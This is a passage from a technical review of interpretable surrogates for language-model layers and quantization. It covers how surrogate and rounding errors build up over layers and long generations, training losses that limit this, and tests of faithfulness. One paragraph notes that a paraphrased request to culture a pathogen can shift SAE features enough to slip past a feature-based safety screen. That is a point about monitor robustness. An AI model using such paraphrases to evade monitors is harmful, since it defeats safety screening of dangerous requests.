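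Finally, results need to be broken down by position, because an average over 2,000 tokens can't show whether errors grow. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) did this for models that write protein sequences. In one of them, ProtGPT2, the KL divergence from the unquantized model rose moderately towards the end of the sequence. Errors may have built up, but later positions may also have been harder to predict. The paper therefore also grouped positions by the original model's entropy, which is high where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If divergence still rises with position among tokens of similar entropy, accumulation is a more likely explanation.

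### A complete protocol

These measures and controls fit into a single experiment:

1. Choose prompts that the surrogate did not train on and that have checkable answers. Run everything in 32-bit arithmetic on the same hardware.
2. Let the original model write greedy answers, then repeat the run with a different batch size to get the noise floor.
3. Run the replacement model over the original's answers with forced decoding. Record the local error, the KL divergence and the top token at every position. The first changed top token gives the survival curve.
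4. Repeat step 3 with random errors of the same size in place of the surrogate's error.
5. Let the replacement model write its own greedy answers. Run both models over them and record the KL divergence at every position, in the same direction as before.
6. Sample several answers per prompt from each model. Compare accuracy, length and repetition, and split the original's samples into halves as a baseline.
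7. Break down the results by position and by the original's entropy.

If the replacement model has several surrogates, step 3 should include both a clean-input and an error-propagating run.

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher replaces one MLP with a transcoder and tests the original and modified models on 400 maths problems, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. The KL figures, in nats per token, cover only problems on which both models' answers were at least 2,000 tokens long. Otherwise, the later positions would come from a different and probably harder set of problems than the earlier ones.

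| Run (invented numbers) | Identical after 50 tokens | Identical after 500 tokens | KL, tokens 1–500 | KL, tokens 1,501–2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, different batch size | 100% | 99% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random signs, original's text | 78% | 24% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Transcoder, original's text | 52% | 6% | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Transcoder, its own text | – | – | 0.010 | 0.019 |

Rounding accounts for almost none of the divergence, since 99% of the original model's texts have not diverged after 500 tokens when only the batch size changes. The transcoder's error causes 2.5 times as much KL divergence as the same error with random signs, so the divergence depends on the error's pattern as well as its size.

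The divergence hardly rises with position on the original model's text, which suggests that errors stored in the cache aren't building up over this length. It nearly doubles on the transcoder model's own text. Before attributing that rise to feedback, the researcher should check that it remains among tokens of similar entropy.

The divergence adds up to about 21 nats over 2,000 tokens of the original model's text, which is far too much to put a useful limit on the change in accuracy, so accuracy has to be measured directly. With one sampled answer per problem, 46 answers change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, a net loss of 4 points. Two samples from the original model differ almost as often, with 31 changes one way and 33 the other. If the transcoder had no effect on accuracy, a net change of at least 16 among 76 changed answers would still occur about 9% of the time, so one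 sample per problem isn't enough to tell whether it has an effect.

The researcher therefore draws eight answers per problem from each model. The original model scores 70.2% on one half of its samples and 69.8% on the other, and the transcoder model scores 66.1% overall. The drop is now about ten times the difference between the halves, so it is probably real.

Answer length helps explain why the transcoder model solves fewer problems. In the first set of samples, 3 of the original model's answers and 14 of the transcoder model's hit the 4,000-token limit. If the 11 extra cases are loops on problems that the original solved, they account for 11 of the net 16 correct answers lost. Finding out what starts the loops would then be more useful than lowering the average divergence.

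## Training replacements whose errors do not build up

Researchers usually train each surrogate separately on clean inputs to reduce its local error. The training loss therefore does not measure how the surrogate responds to the altered inputs it receives when several surrogates run together.

Separate training also ignores how errors combine. If two surrogates each make an error of length 1, their squared errors add up to 2 whether the errors reinforce each other or cancel out in the residual stream.

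Copying each layer more accurately doesn't necessarily help either. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended their neuron-based surrogate with a linear path from the layer's input and an extra correction for each active neuron, which improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. They had brought the surrogate's KL divergence below that of transcoders with a simpler linear correction, trained on KL divergence as well as reconstruction error.

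ReSAEs make altered inputs more like training inputs, and prompt-specific error terms remove the alteration, but neither trains a surrogate to be accurate on altered inputs. Doing that requires changing the training loss.

### Matching the final prediction

In end-to-end training, the rest of the model runs on the surrogate's output, and the loss includes the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the original model's. This term penalizes the surrogate's errors according to how much they change the prediction after passing through the later layers.

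This is expensive. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that it quadruples the computation, because every step needs a run of the original model, a run of the modified one and additional backward passes. He found that a short final phase gives most of the benefit. He trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then switched to this loss for the last 25 million:

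½ × (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for each batch so that both terms count equally. With a squared error of 50 and a divergence of 0.1 nats, α is 500. (The training step has to treat α as a constant, or the KL divergence would cancel out.)

The short phase reduced the loss added by SAEs by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it did at least as well as end-to-end training from the start, in about half the time, for SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but worse for SAEs with 20. Other small repairs gave overlapping gains, and a very simple adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit. The damage this training removes therefore seems to have a simple common cause.

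The squared error is worth keeping in the loss. When Karvonen trained on KL divergence alone, the prediction loss was almost the same but the reconstruction was much worse, because many different activations can lead to the same prediction. This may do no harm with a single surrogate, but a second surrogate in a later layer would receive activations unlike those it trained on. Karvonen replaced only one activation at a time, so his results don't show whether the short phase slows the build-up of errors across layers.

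Its effect on the features was mixed. SAEs with ReLU units got better at isolating single concepts but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features changed less, and in no consistent direction. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several such tests, despite a similar prediction loss.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use the final prediction more cheaply. Each of their surrogates predicts the residual stream after a layer from a few features of the stream before it. They train the last surrogate on KL divergence, then work backwards. Each earlier surrogate minimizes

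‖ẑ − z‖²

where z is the set of feature activations that the next surrogate computes from the original stream, and ẑ is the set it computes from the predicted stream. An error counts only if it changes the next surrogate's features. The method takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training and less than half as long as end-to-end training.

However, every surrogate still trains on clean inputs. Kaneko and colleagues note that using the surrogates at all layers introduces an error at each layer, which then propagates to later layers.

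### Training on altered inputs

The next step is to train the surrogates together, so that each one receives activations altered by the earlier ones. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and trained these only on the KL divergence of the final prediction. One group of transcoders was trained on clean inputs, another on altered inputs, and a third with only one MLP replaced at a time. They then tested the groups under conditions the transcoders had not been trained for. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats.

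| Training | Test | Loss added (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | Clean inputs | 0.18 at best |
| Clean inputs | Altered inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Altered inputs | Altered inputs | 0.32 at best |
| Altered inputs | Clean inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| One layer at a time | One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One layer at a time | All four layers | 0.56 to 0.99 |

Training on altered inputs works if the only aim is a model that runs without the original running alongside it. Transcoders trained on clean inputs lowered the typical probability of the correct token by at least 94% in the test that let errors propagate.

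But the transcoders trained on altered inputs no longer imitated their own layers. An accurate copy of an MLP should do at least as well on clean inputs as on altered ones, but these did far worse. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for errors made by earlier ones. Suppose the transcoder in layer 1 always leaves out a certain vector. The one in layer 2 can learn to add it back, which improves the final prediction. When the layer 2 transcoder is given a clean input, it still adds the vector, and the result is wrong.

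Transcoders that receive clean inputs can still learn to offset one another's errors, because their errors add together in the residual stream and the loss depends only on the combined effect. This offsetting may depend on the inputs staying clean, which would explain why this group did so badly when the inputs changed.

Transcoders trained one layer at a time can't adapt to one another, and they were the most robust of the three groups. Used together, they did about four to five times as much damage as a single one did on average, so their errors roughly added up or compounded slightly.

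Training on the final prediction also made the features less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained to copy their own layers and 0.44 for those trained on the final prediction.

VPD, the paper's own method, was much less sensitive to the test condition. VPD splits each weight matrix into many simple parts that add up to the original matrix, then learns which parts each input needs. During training, it removes different combinations of the unneeded parts across many layers, some chosen at random and others chosen to do the most damage, so the remaining parts have to work with many kinds of altered input. VPD added 0.32 to 0.42 nats in all three tests, though the best transcoders did better in the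 condition they were trained for.

These transcoders were trained without a loss term for matching the outputs of the layers they replaced, so the experiment shows what can go wrong when the final prediction is the only target. It doesn't rule out training on altered inputs with more constraints.

### Bridging losses

A bridging loss adds such a constraint. It runs some layers from one of the two models and the remaining layers from the other, and penalizes any change in the final prediction.

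Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) linked an ordinary transformer to a more readable one, in which most weights are zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The two models represent text differently, so the researchers trained small translators, called bridges, between them before every attention and MLP step. They then switched from one model to the other at various points and trained the sparse model to keep the resulting prediction close to the ordinary model's.

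Hu and colleagues adapted the idea for the transcoder adapters mentioned earlier. Their replacement model keeps the original's residual stream, so it needs no translators. Let y be the original model's final prediction, M_ℓ its layer ℓ, and M̂_ℓ the same layer with a surrogate. As before, h_ℓ and ĥ_ℓ are the residual streams of the original and replacement models. The two bridging losses are

Σ_ℓ KL(y ‖ M_L(… M_(ℓ+1)(ĥ_ℓ)))

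Σ_ℓ KL(y ‖ M̂_L(… M̂_(ℓ+1)(h_ℓ)))

In a model with 28 layers and a switch after layer 10, the upper formula uses surrogates for layers 1 to 10 and the original layers 11 to 28. The early surrogates therefore have to produce activations that the original model can use, and can't leave errors for later surrogates to repair. In the lower formula, the original model runs layers 1 to 10 and surrogates run layers 11 to 28. If the surrogate in layer 11 had learned to always add back a vector missing from its usual input, it would introduce an error here, because its input already contains that vector.

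A 28-layer model allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations of original and replaced layers. The bridging losses cover only the combinations that switch once between original and replaced layers. Running even these takes a lot of compute, so Hu and colleagues pick one random switching point at each training step.

Their full loss gives equal weight to both bridging losses, the KL divergence with every surrogate in place, and

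Σ_ℓ ‖ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ‖² / ‖h_ℓ‖²

The training loss also includes a sparsity penalty. The numerator of the error term is the squared deviation accumulated by layer ℓ, not the local error of that layer's surrogate. On its own, this term would reward a surrogate for cancelling errors from earlier layers.

### Adapters for a reasoning model

Hu and colleagues' original model is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long examples of reasoning. In each of the 28 layers, they put the base model's MLP in place of the reasoning model's and added a transcoder with 8,192 features beside it:

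MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

The researchers trained only the transcoders and took attention and all other parts from the reasoning model. They trained on about 380 million tokens of reasoning text and made five versions, whose averages ranged from 0.1 to 10 active features per token per layer.

For comparison, they tested a hybrid with the base model's MLPs and no transcoders. They also trained all of this hybrid's MLP weights to match the reasoning model's predictions, which estimates the best result possible without a sparsity limit. In the table, the middle column comes from forced decoding on the reasoning model's own text. The last column gives the share of answers that fell into repetition, averaged over four maths and science benchmarks.

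| Model | Different top token | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | – | 0.2% |
| Base model | 39.2% | – |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active features | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, 10 active features | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The densest adapters closed 97% of the gap between the plain hybrid and the retrained one, so most of their remaining error probably comes from the training text, which a different model wrote, and little from sparsity.

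The adapters also worked in free-running generation. Their answers were about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25, a harder competition test. The plain hybrid's answers averaged only 1,000 to 1,700 tokens. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the reasoning model's accuracy gain over the base model. Almost none of these long answers can have matched the reasoning model's word for word, but many still reached the right result.

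With the densest adapters, 6.0% of answers on AIME25 and 2.8% on MATH500 became repetitive, compared with 0% and 0.2% for the reasoning model. These answers were cut off where the repetition began, and any result was taken from the text before that point. AIME25 answers were about three times as long as MATH500 answers, so the failure rate per token was no higher on AIME25. With the sparsest adapters, the shares were 26.7% and 3.6%, a bigger difference than length alone would explain. Harder problems may cause more repetition, or errors may build up faster in the sparser versions.

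### Testing one part at a time

Hu and colleagues tested whether the adapters depended on one another by using them in only the first k layers, only the last k, or a single layer. Every mixture had a lower KL divergence than the model with all 28 adapters, and the divergence fell steadily as more of the original layers were restored. If the later adapters had mainly been correcting errors made by the earlier ones, replacing only the first k layers could have produced a higher divergence than replacing every layer.

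Two of these tests closely resemble the training, because the bridging losses use the same mixtures, with the first or last k layers replaced. Single-layer replacement is better evidence, because training included it only at the first and last layers. Errors still accumulated, since each added adapter increased the divergence, but no hidden error was larger than the one visible in the final prediction.

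Adapters trained without the bridging losses still kept the deviation in the residual stream very low, but the KL divergence of the mixed models rose substantially, most of all when adapters replaced only the last k layers. In that test, the late adapters received clean activations from the original layers below, but without the bridging losses they had trained only on altered ones, like the transcoders that failed Bushnaq and colleagues' clean-input test. So a small deviation with all the adapters in place doesn't show that each one imitates its own layer. Hu and colleagues ran this comparison on mixed models under forced decoding, so it is unclear whether the bridging losses also make long answers more coherent.

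### Much less to approximate

The adapters had a far easier task than ordinary transcoders. The base model's own MLPs stayed in place, so the adapters had to supply only what fine-tuning had changed. Even without adapters, the hybrid chose the reasoning model's top token at 71.5% of positions. The adapters needed at most about 10 active features per layer, whereas surrogates that reproduce a whole layer typically use 20 to 200.

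The base MLPs probably help to contain errors too, because they should damp small disturbances much as the reasoning model's MLPs do.

The adapters therefore don't show that a model with 28 fully replaced MLPs could write 13,000 coherent tokens. They also leave the base model's computation unexplained. Gao and colleagues used bridging losses with a model that replaces every layer of the original, but the original had only four layers. They call the results preliminary and estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

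### Cancelling inherited error in quantization

Some quantization methods deliberately train later layers to compensate. They process the layers in order and adjust each one's weights before rounding, so that its output on the altered input comes close to the original output on the original input. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, analyses a method called quantization error propagation (QEP), which replaces the weights W with

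W* = W + α W (X − X̂) X̂ᵀ (X̂ X̂ᵀ)⁻¹

and then rounds them. X and X̂ hold the layer's inputs in the original and quantized models on a sample of text, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the layer's output is as close to the original as any choice of unrounded weights can make it on that sample.

Rounding can spoil the benefit. Take two layers that each multiply by 1, with an input of 1. Rounding turns the first weight into 1.1, so the second layer receives 1.1. The correction changes the second weight to 1/1.1, or 0.909, which would restore the output to exactly 1. But this weight needs rounding too:

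| Rounding error in the second weight | Output without correction | Output with correction |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The correction removes one of the two rounding errors. This helps when the errors have the same sign but hurts when they have opposite signs, because they would otherwise have nearly cancelled. If both cases are equally likely, the correction lowers the average squared error from 0.022 to 0.012.

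Guo proves that compensation never increases the average squared error of the output in a linear network of any depth if three conditions hold. The rounding errors must average zero regardless of what happened in earlier layers, the same rule must determine their size with and without compensation, and the strength of the compensation must be fixed in advance. One form of randomized rounding meets the first two conditions if the rounding grid has no upper or lower limit.

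Compensation can greatly reduce the error. In one class of random linear networks, if rounding in each layer adds squared error equal to 1% of the squared signal, the squared error after 64 layers is 89% of the squared signal without compensation and about 1% with it. Full compensation removes nearly all the error except the last layer's noise.

The guarantee fails once the network contains ReLU units. In one of Guo's two-layer examples, compensation raises the average squared error from 0.0056 to 0.0082. The output should be zero, and compensation makes positive outputs rarer but larger. The guarantee can also fail when no unit switches on or off, because the same correction applies to the whole sample. The correction may reduce the error on inputs where a unit is off, which doesn't change the unit's output, and increase it on inputs where the unit is on.

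Compensation can also increase the output error under ordinary rounding. Suppose three successive layers have weights 1.4, 2 and 0.72, whose product is 2.016, and the only permitted weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Rounding each weight separately gives 1, 2 and 1, with a product of 2. Full compensation gives 1, 3 and 1, with a product of 3. It brings the second layer closer to its target of 2.8, but the third weight rounds to 1 either way, so the final product is further from the original. Examples like these disprove a published guarantee that QEP never increases the output error.

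In practice, compensation often helps. Guo rounded Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to 4 bits and applied half-strength compensation, fitting it separately on three samples of text. Compensation lowered average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.64 to 12.32 for Qwen and from 8.26 to 8.03 for Llama. Perplexity fell in all 12 combinations of model, test text and sample.

Tuning the strength of the correction was less reliable. One rule chose the strength for each group of weights using the whole network's loss, and another used the group's own output error. With Llama, the first rule was 0.021 nats better than the second on the text used for tuning, but 0.007 nats worse on new Wikipedia text and 0.075 nats worse on a novel. A correction for inherited errors can therefore overfit the text used to build it, even when it is tuned to improve the final prediction.

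A compensated layer is also no longer a copy of the original layer. In the example with two weights of 1, the corrected second weight turns a clean input of 1 into 0.909 even before rounding. This is a defect in an interpretable surrogate, because people would mistake the correction for something the original layer does. It doesn't matter in a quantized model, where the layer never receives clean inputs and nobody tries to interpret it.

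Guo's guarantee doesn't carry over to transcoders or SAEs either, because their errors are partly predictable and don't average to zero on every input. Predictable errors are also the easiest for a later surrogate to learn to cancel, which may be why the transcoders trained on altered inputs came to depend on errors from the layers below them.

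## What divergence and agreement show about an interpretable surrogate

An interpretable surrogate is faithful to a layer if it reaches the same output through the same steps. Comparing texts or predictions tests only the output, so neither a match nor a difference proves whether an explanation based on the surrogate is right.

### When the texts diverge

Rounding alone can change most of a model's long answers, for example when the model runs on a different GPU, even though its mechanism is the same. So if the replacement model writes a different text, that doesn't by itself show that the surrogate is unfaithful.

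Divergence well above the noise floor shows that the surrogate makes errors that matter, but they may be small. Suppose the original model scores "all" 0.29 nats above "the", because the layer under study raises "all" relative to "the" by 3 nats and the rest of the model lowers it by 2.71. If the surrogate raises it by only 2.6 nats, the replacement model outputs "the". The text changes even though the surrogate reproduces 87% of the layer's contribution. An explanation based on the surrogate's features would be incomplete, but what it includes could still be correct.

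The inference needs two more pieces of evidence. First, the models' predictions must differ by clearly more than the noise floor when both are given the same text. Second, the error must affect the behaviour that the explanation is about. Suppose an explanation attributes the word "telephone" to a feature for patent offices. If the surrogate produces "telephone" only after the researcher adds back what it failed to reconstruct, the explanation leaves out something necessary. If suppressing the feature's contribution in the original model doesn't make "telephone" less likely, the explanation is wrong about that feature.

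A similar problem arises when a small change in the prompt changes which features are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Averaged over layers, only about 11 of the 20 stayed the same with GPT-2's SAEs, compared with about 18 with its transcoders. In their opening example, a request about culturing a pathogen activates features for pathogens, but a paraphrase activates features for workplace culture, so someone who screens requests by their features might let the paraphrase through.

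However, the original model also changed its next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. When the original model processes a paraphrase differently, a faithful surrogate's features should change too. A fairer test would use only paraphrases that hardly affect the original model's activations.

### When the outputs agree

A small network shows why agreement isn't enough. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

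e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1. Otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder can skip the second step, because its first-layer features can write directly to the second layer's output. It needs one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the expression true. The feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 is

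ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

It equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the other 15. The sum of the four features is exactly i.

Cross-layer transcoders trained on this network do learn such shortcuts. Under enough pressure to be sparse, one transcoder used eight features in the first layer and none in the second, and still reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 inputs. Anyone reading its circuit would conclude that the network goes from inputs to answer in one step.

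A researcher can expose the mistake with an intervention that erases e, f, g and h before the second layer. The network then outputs 0 for every input, while the shortcut still gives the right answer. Testing new inputs may never expose the mistake, because the two formulas for i agree exactly whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1. They can differ outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

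The usual training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on a feature depends on its activation and on the length of its concatenated output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length 2. If four features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when one feature writes to several layers than when several features write to one layer each.

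This is harder to show in real language models, since nobody knows their true circuits. Cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. Ameisen and colleagues point to a possible case in the Copenhagen prompt described earlier. In the ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder's graph doesn't show this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is unfaithful if the exchange also occurs in the original model.

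The choice of surrogate can change the conclusion. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a common software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In a graph built from ordinary transcoders, this prediction comes partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. A graph built from a cross-layer transcoder leads almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, which suggests pure memorization. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorized. This favours the explanation based on verb features but isn't conclusive.

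Ordinary transcoders can't skip layers, but they can still respond to input changes differently from the MLPs they approximate. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Using only the transcoder features that closely copy single neurons also gave 0.3, while using all the other features gave about 0.05.

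In pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, features with a close match in the other run made up 30% of feature activations when each transcoder had 32,000 features, and 14% when each had a million. Two equally accurate transcoders can therefore explain the same layer with largely different features. This result comes from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active. JumpReLU transcoders, another common type, had many more features that recurred between runs and did not copy a neuron.

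### What the surrogate is for

How much these problems matter depends on what a researcher wants to do with the surrogate.

| Use | What has to match | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a text that the original model has already written | The steps of the original's computation on that text | Share of influence that avoids error terms; interventions on the original model |
| Predicting the original's behaviour on new inputs | How the output responds when the input changes | Predictions on new and unusual prompts without error terms; worst-case bounds |
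| Running in the original's place | The quality of the results | Free-running generation, accuracy, repetition and answer length |

A surrogate can be good for one use and bad for another. The shortcut in the small network could replace the original and predict its output for any input between −1 and 1, but it would misrepresent the steps the original takes to compute that output. The transcoder adapters described earlier could often replace the original because they reached the right result, though in different wording.

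Error terms fitted to one prompt are useful mainly for explaining a fixed text. Suppose a layer computes x², and its surrogate computes 1.8x − 1. At x = 1 the layer gives 1 and the surrogate 0.8, so an error term of 0.2 makes the match exact. With that error term held fixed, the layer gives 1.21 and the corrected surrogate 1.18 at x = 1.1, but at x = 3 they give 9 and 4.6. A surrogate that always outputs 0 would also match exactly at x = 1, with an error term of 1, but its corrected output would stay at 1 for every other x.

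Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point. This slightly overstates what their model guarantees, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope at that point, while an error term guarantees only the value.

Computing the error terms for a new prompt requires running the original model on that prompt, which also produces the output the surrogate would be used to predict. A surrogate that needs error terms therefore can't predict the original's output in advance or run in its place.

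### Explaining a long chain of reasoning

Error terms keep errors from building up, however long the text is, so a researcher can explain, for example, a model's 4,000-token solution to a maths problem token by token.

Correcting the surrogate's errors leaves a large unexplained remainder. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. Correcting every MLP output over 4,000 tokens therefore takes 128,000 error vectors, or about 524 million numbers that people can't interpret.

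The gaps also compound when one step depends on another. In the example graph described earlier, 61% of the influence on the next token passed only through features. If an answer depends on a chain of five tokens, each with that same share, and the shares multiply, only about 8% of the influence passes only through features along the whole chain.

Graphs of this kind also take the model's attention patterns as given. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced its answer, B, to a feature on the text of that option but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap in explaining reasoning, because a model that is reasoning constantly has to find the right earlier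 result.

Each graph explains one token given the text before it. If the model had picked a different token at position 500, it would have continued a different text, for which the researcher has no error terms. Four thousand graphs can help explain how each token followed from the previous ones, but they can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer after a different token. The simplest way to find out is to have the original model continue from the changed token several times.

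Ameisen and colleagues use graphs to form hypotheses, not as proof, and test those hypotheses by changing features in the original model. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. However, reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

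This test is much better evidence than matching outputs, because a wrong hypothesis can fail it. But the researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers, and reported the layers with the largest effect. They call this validation very coarse. It supports the claim that a group of features matters, but it doesn't validate every connection in the graph.

### Surrogates good enough to replace the layer

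Oldfield and colleagues argue that a surrogate should be accurate enough to work without corrections. Poor surrogates may miss important parts of what a layer does, and they have to run alongside the original, which adds computation. An accurate surrogate can replace the layer. Its features are then part of the model that generates the text, so explaining that text doesn't require them to match the original's mechanism.

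They claim only that accuracy is "some evidence" of faithfulness, and their own design shows why the caution is justified. The output of an MxD is

(Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz)

where ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The right-hand factor is the output of an ordinary dense MLP with as many hidden units as the original. The left-hand factor is a list of scaling factors, which depend on the few active experts. If one expert were always active and set every factor to 1, the MxD could copy the original MLP perfectly and explain nothing.

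The trained MxDs learned a shared expert that performs a common transformation, but the other experts specialized. Single experts identified the topics of news articles and steered the model's writing about as well as transcoder features did. An MxD is therefore more than a copy of the MLP in another form. Still, knowing which expert is active doesn't fully explain its output, which also depends on the dense hidden units.

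Reconstructing a layer's output more accurately also doesn't always make a surrogate a better replacement for that layer. The corrected neurons of Shabalin and Piotrowski, described earlier, reconstruct the output less accurately than transcoders but replace the layer more accurately. This held across several models, and they conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

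The comparison is somewhat biased towards neurons, because the researchers tuned the neurons' correction, a matrix that multiplies their combined output, partly on KL divergence but didn't tune the transcoders this way. Karvonen found that a short phase of similar training helped SAEs, so tuned transcoders might close some of the gap.

The correction matrix improves the prediction but doesn't make the retained neurons a more faithful description of the original model. It changes the direction in which each retained neuron writes, so that these neurons can make up for the thousands left out. Someone reading the corrected directions would therefore attribute to them effects that other neurons produce in the original.

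The case for neurons doesn't depend only on this matrix. Without any correction, the most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did in the late layers of Gemma 3 4B. This is partly by construction, since the neurons are part of the MLP. There is also causal evidence from addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of transcoder features that copy these neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. But they haven't tested how well neuron-based surrogates predict the effects of interventions in general.

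### Guarantees for the worst case

Ladner and Althoff object that these tests measure average behaviour on ordinary text. If a company relies on features to detect dangerous requests, a single paraphrase that hides the relevant feature is enough to evade detection. They therefore want a proof that covers a whole set of inputs.

They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP if, for every input x in the set,

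‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖_∞ ≤ δ

The left side is the largest difference in any single output number. For an SAE, the same definition applies to the activation and its reconstruction. Software for verifying neural networks calculates a δ that this difference cannot exceed for any input in the set. A search for inputs that produce a large difference gives a lower limit, so the true worst case lies between the two.

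In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't just due to an overcautious proof. For the layer 1 SAE, the verified δ was below 1, but GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, and an error of 1 in each would give an error vector with a length of about 28. The paraphrases also changed single activation values by amounts similar to δ, so the SAE's error could be as large as the change it is supposed to reveal.

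Training the SAE at layer 6 to reduce the worst-case error cut the verified bound by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 for every input in the set. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the model itself, which also reacts strongly to paraphrases.

They haven't yet certified a whole model. They build each layer's input set from the activations that sampled paraphrases produce at that layer, and they haven't proved that the activations from other paraphrases stay inside it. Linking the layers requires every possible output of one block to fall within the next block's input set. At layer 6, the sets are about five times too small for this.

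Even a perfect certificate would not show that the surrogate works the same way as the model. In the XOR network, the shortcut has a worst-case error of zero for all inputs between −1 and 1, yet it skips a step in the network's computation. A bound on output error can support predictions about new inputs, but it can't replace interventions as a test of how the model works.

### A worked case: detecting mistakes in reasoning

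In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used surrogates to detect wrong steps in solutions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model solved arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions and school maths problems step by step. The researchers labelled each step as correct or incorrect and discarded everything after the first mistake.

They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLPs, with 131,072 features and 128 active per token. For every step, they built a graph of how the features influenced one another and the prediction. They then trained a classifier on statistics of these graphs, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they were connected.

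The table shows the chance that a random incorrect step gets a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Boolean expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't make a practical error detector. On arithmetic, a threshold that catches 95% of mistakes also flags 37% of correct steps. Since only 1.2% of steps are wrong, it flags about 33 steps for every mistake it catches. The patterns also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on school maths problems, and one trained on those problems scored 45.8% on Boolean expressions, worse than guessing.

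The original model wrote the solutions, so the detection scores apply to its mistakes whichever model the graphs describe. A graph only has to correlate with mistakes to help detect them. The larger claim, that the graphs show how the original model's reasoning fails, depends on whether they describe that model's computation or the surrogate's.

Zhao and colleagues give conflicting indications about whether their analysis included error terms. They say that they replaced every MLP and did all later analysis on the replacement model, but their list of graph statistics includes the influence of "error" nodes. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, such nodes are the error terms fitted to each prompt.

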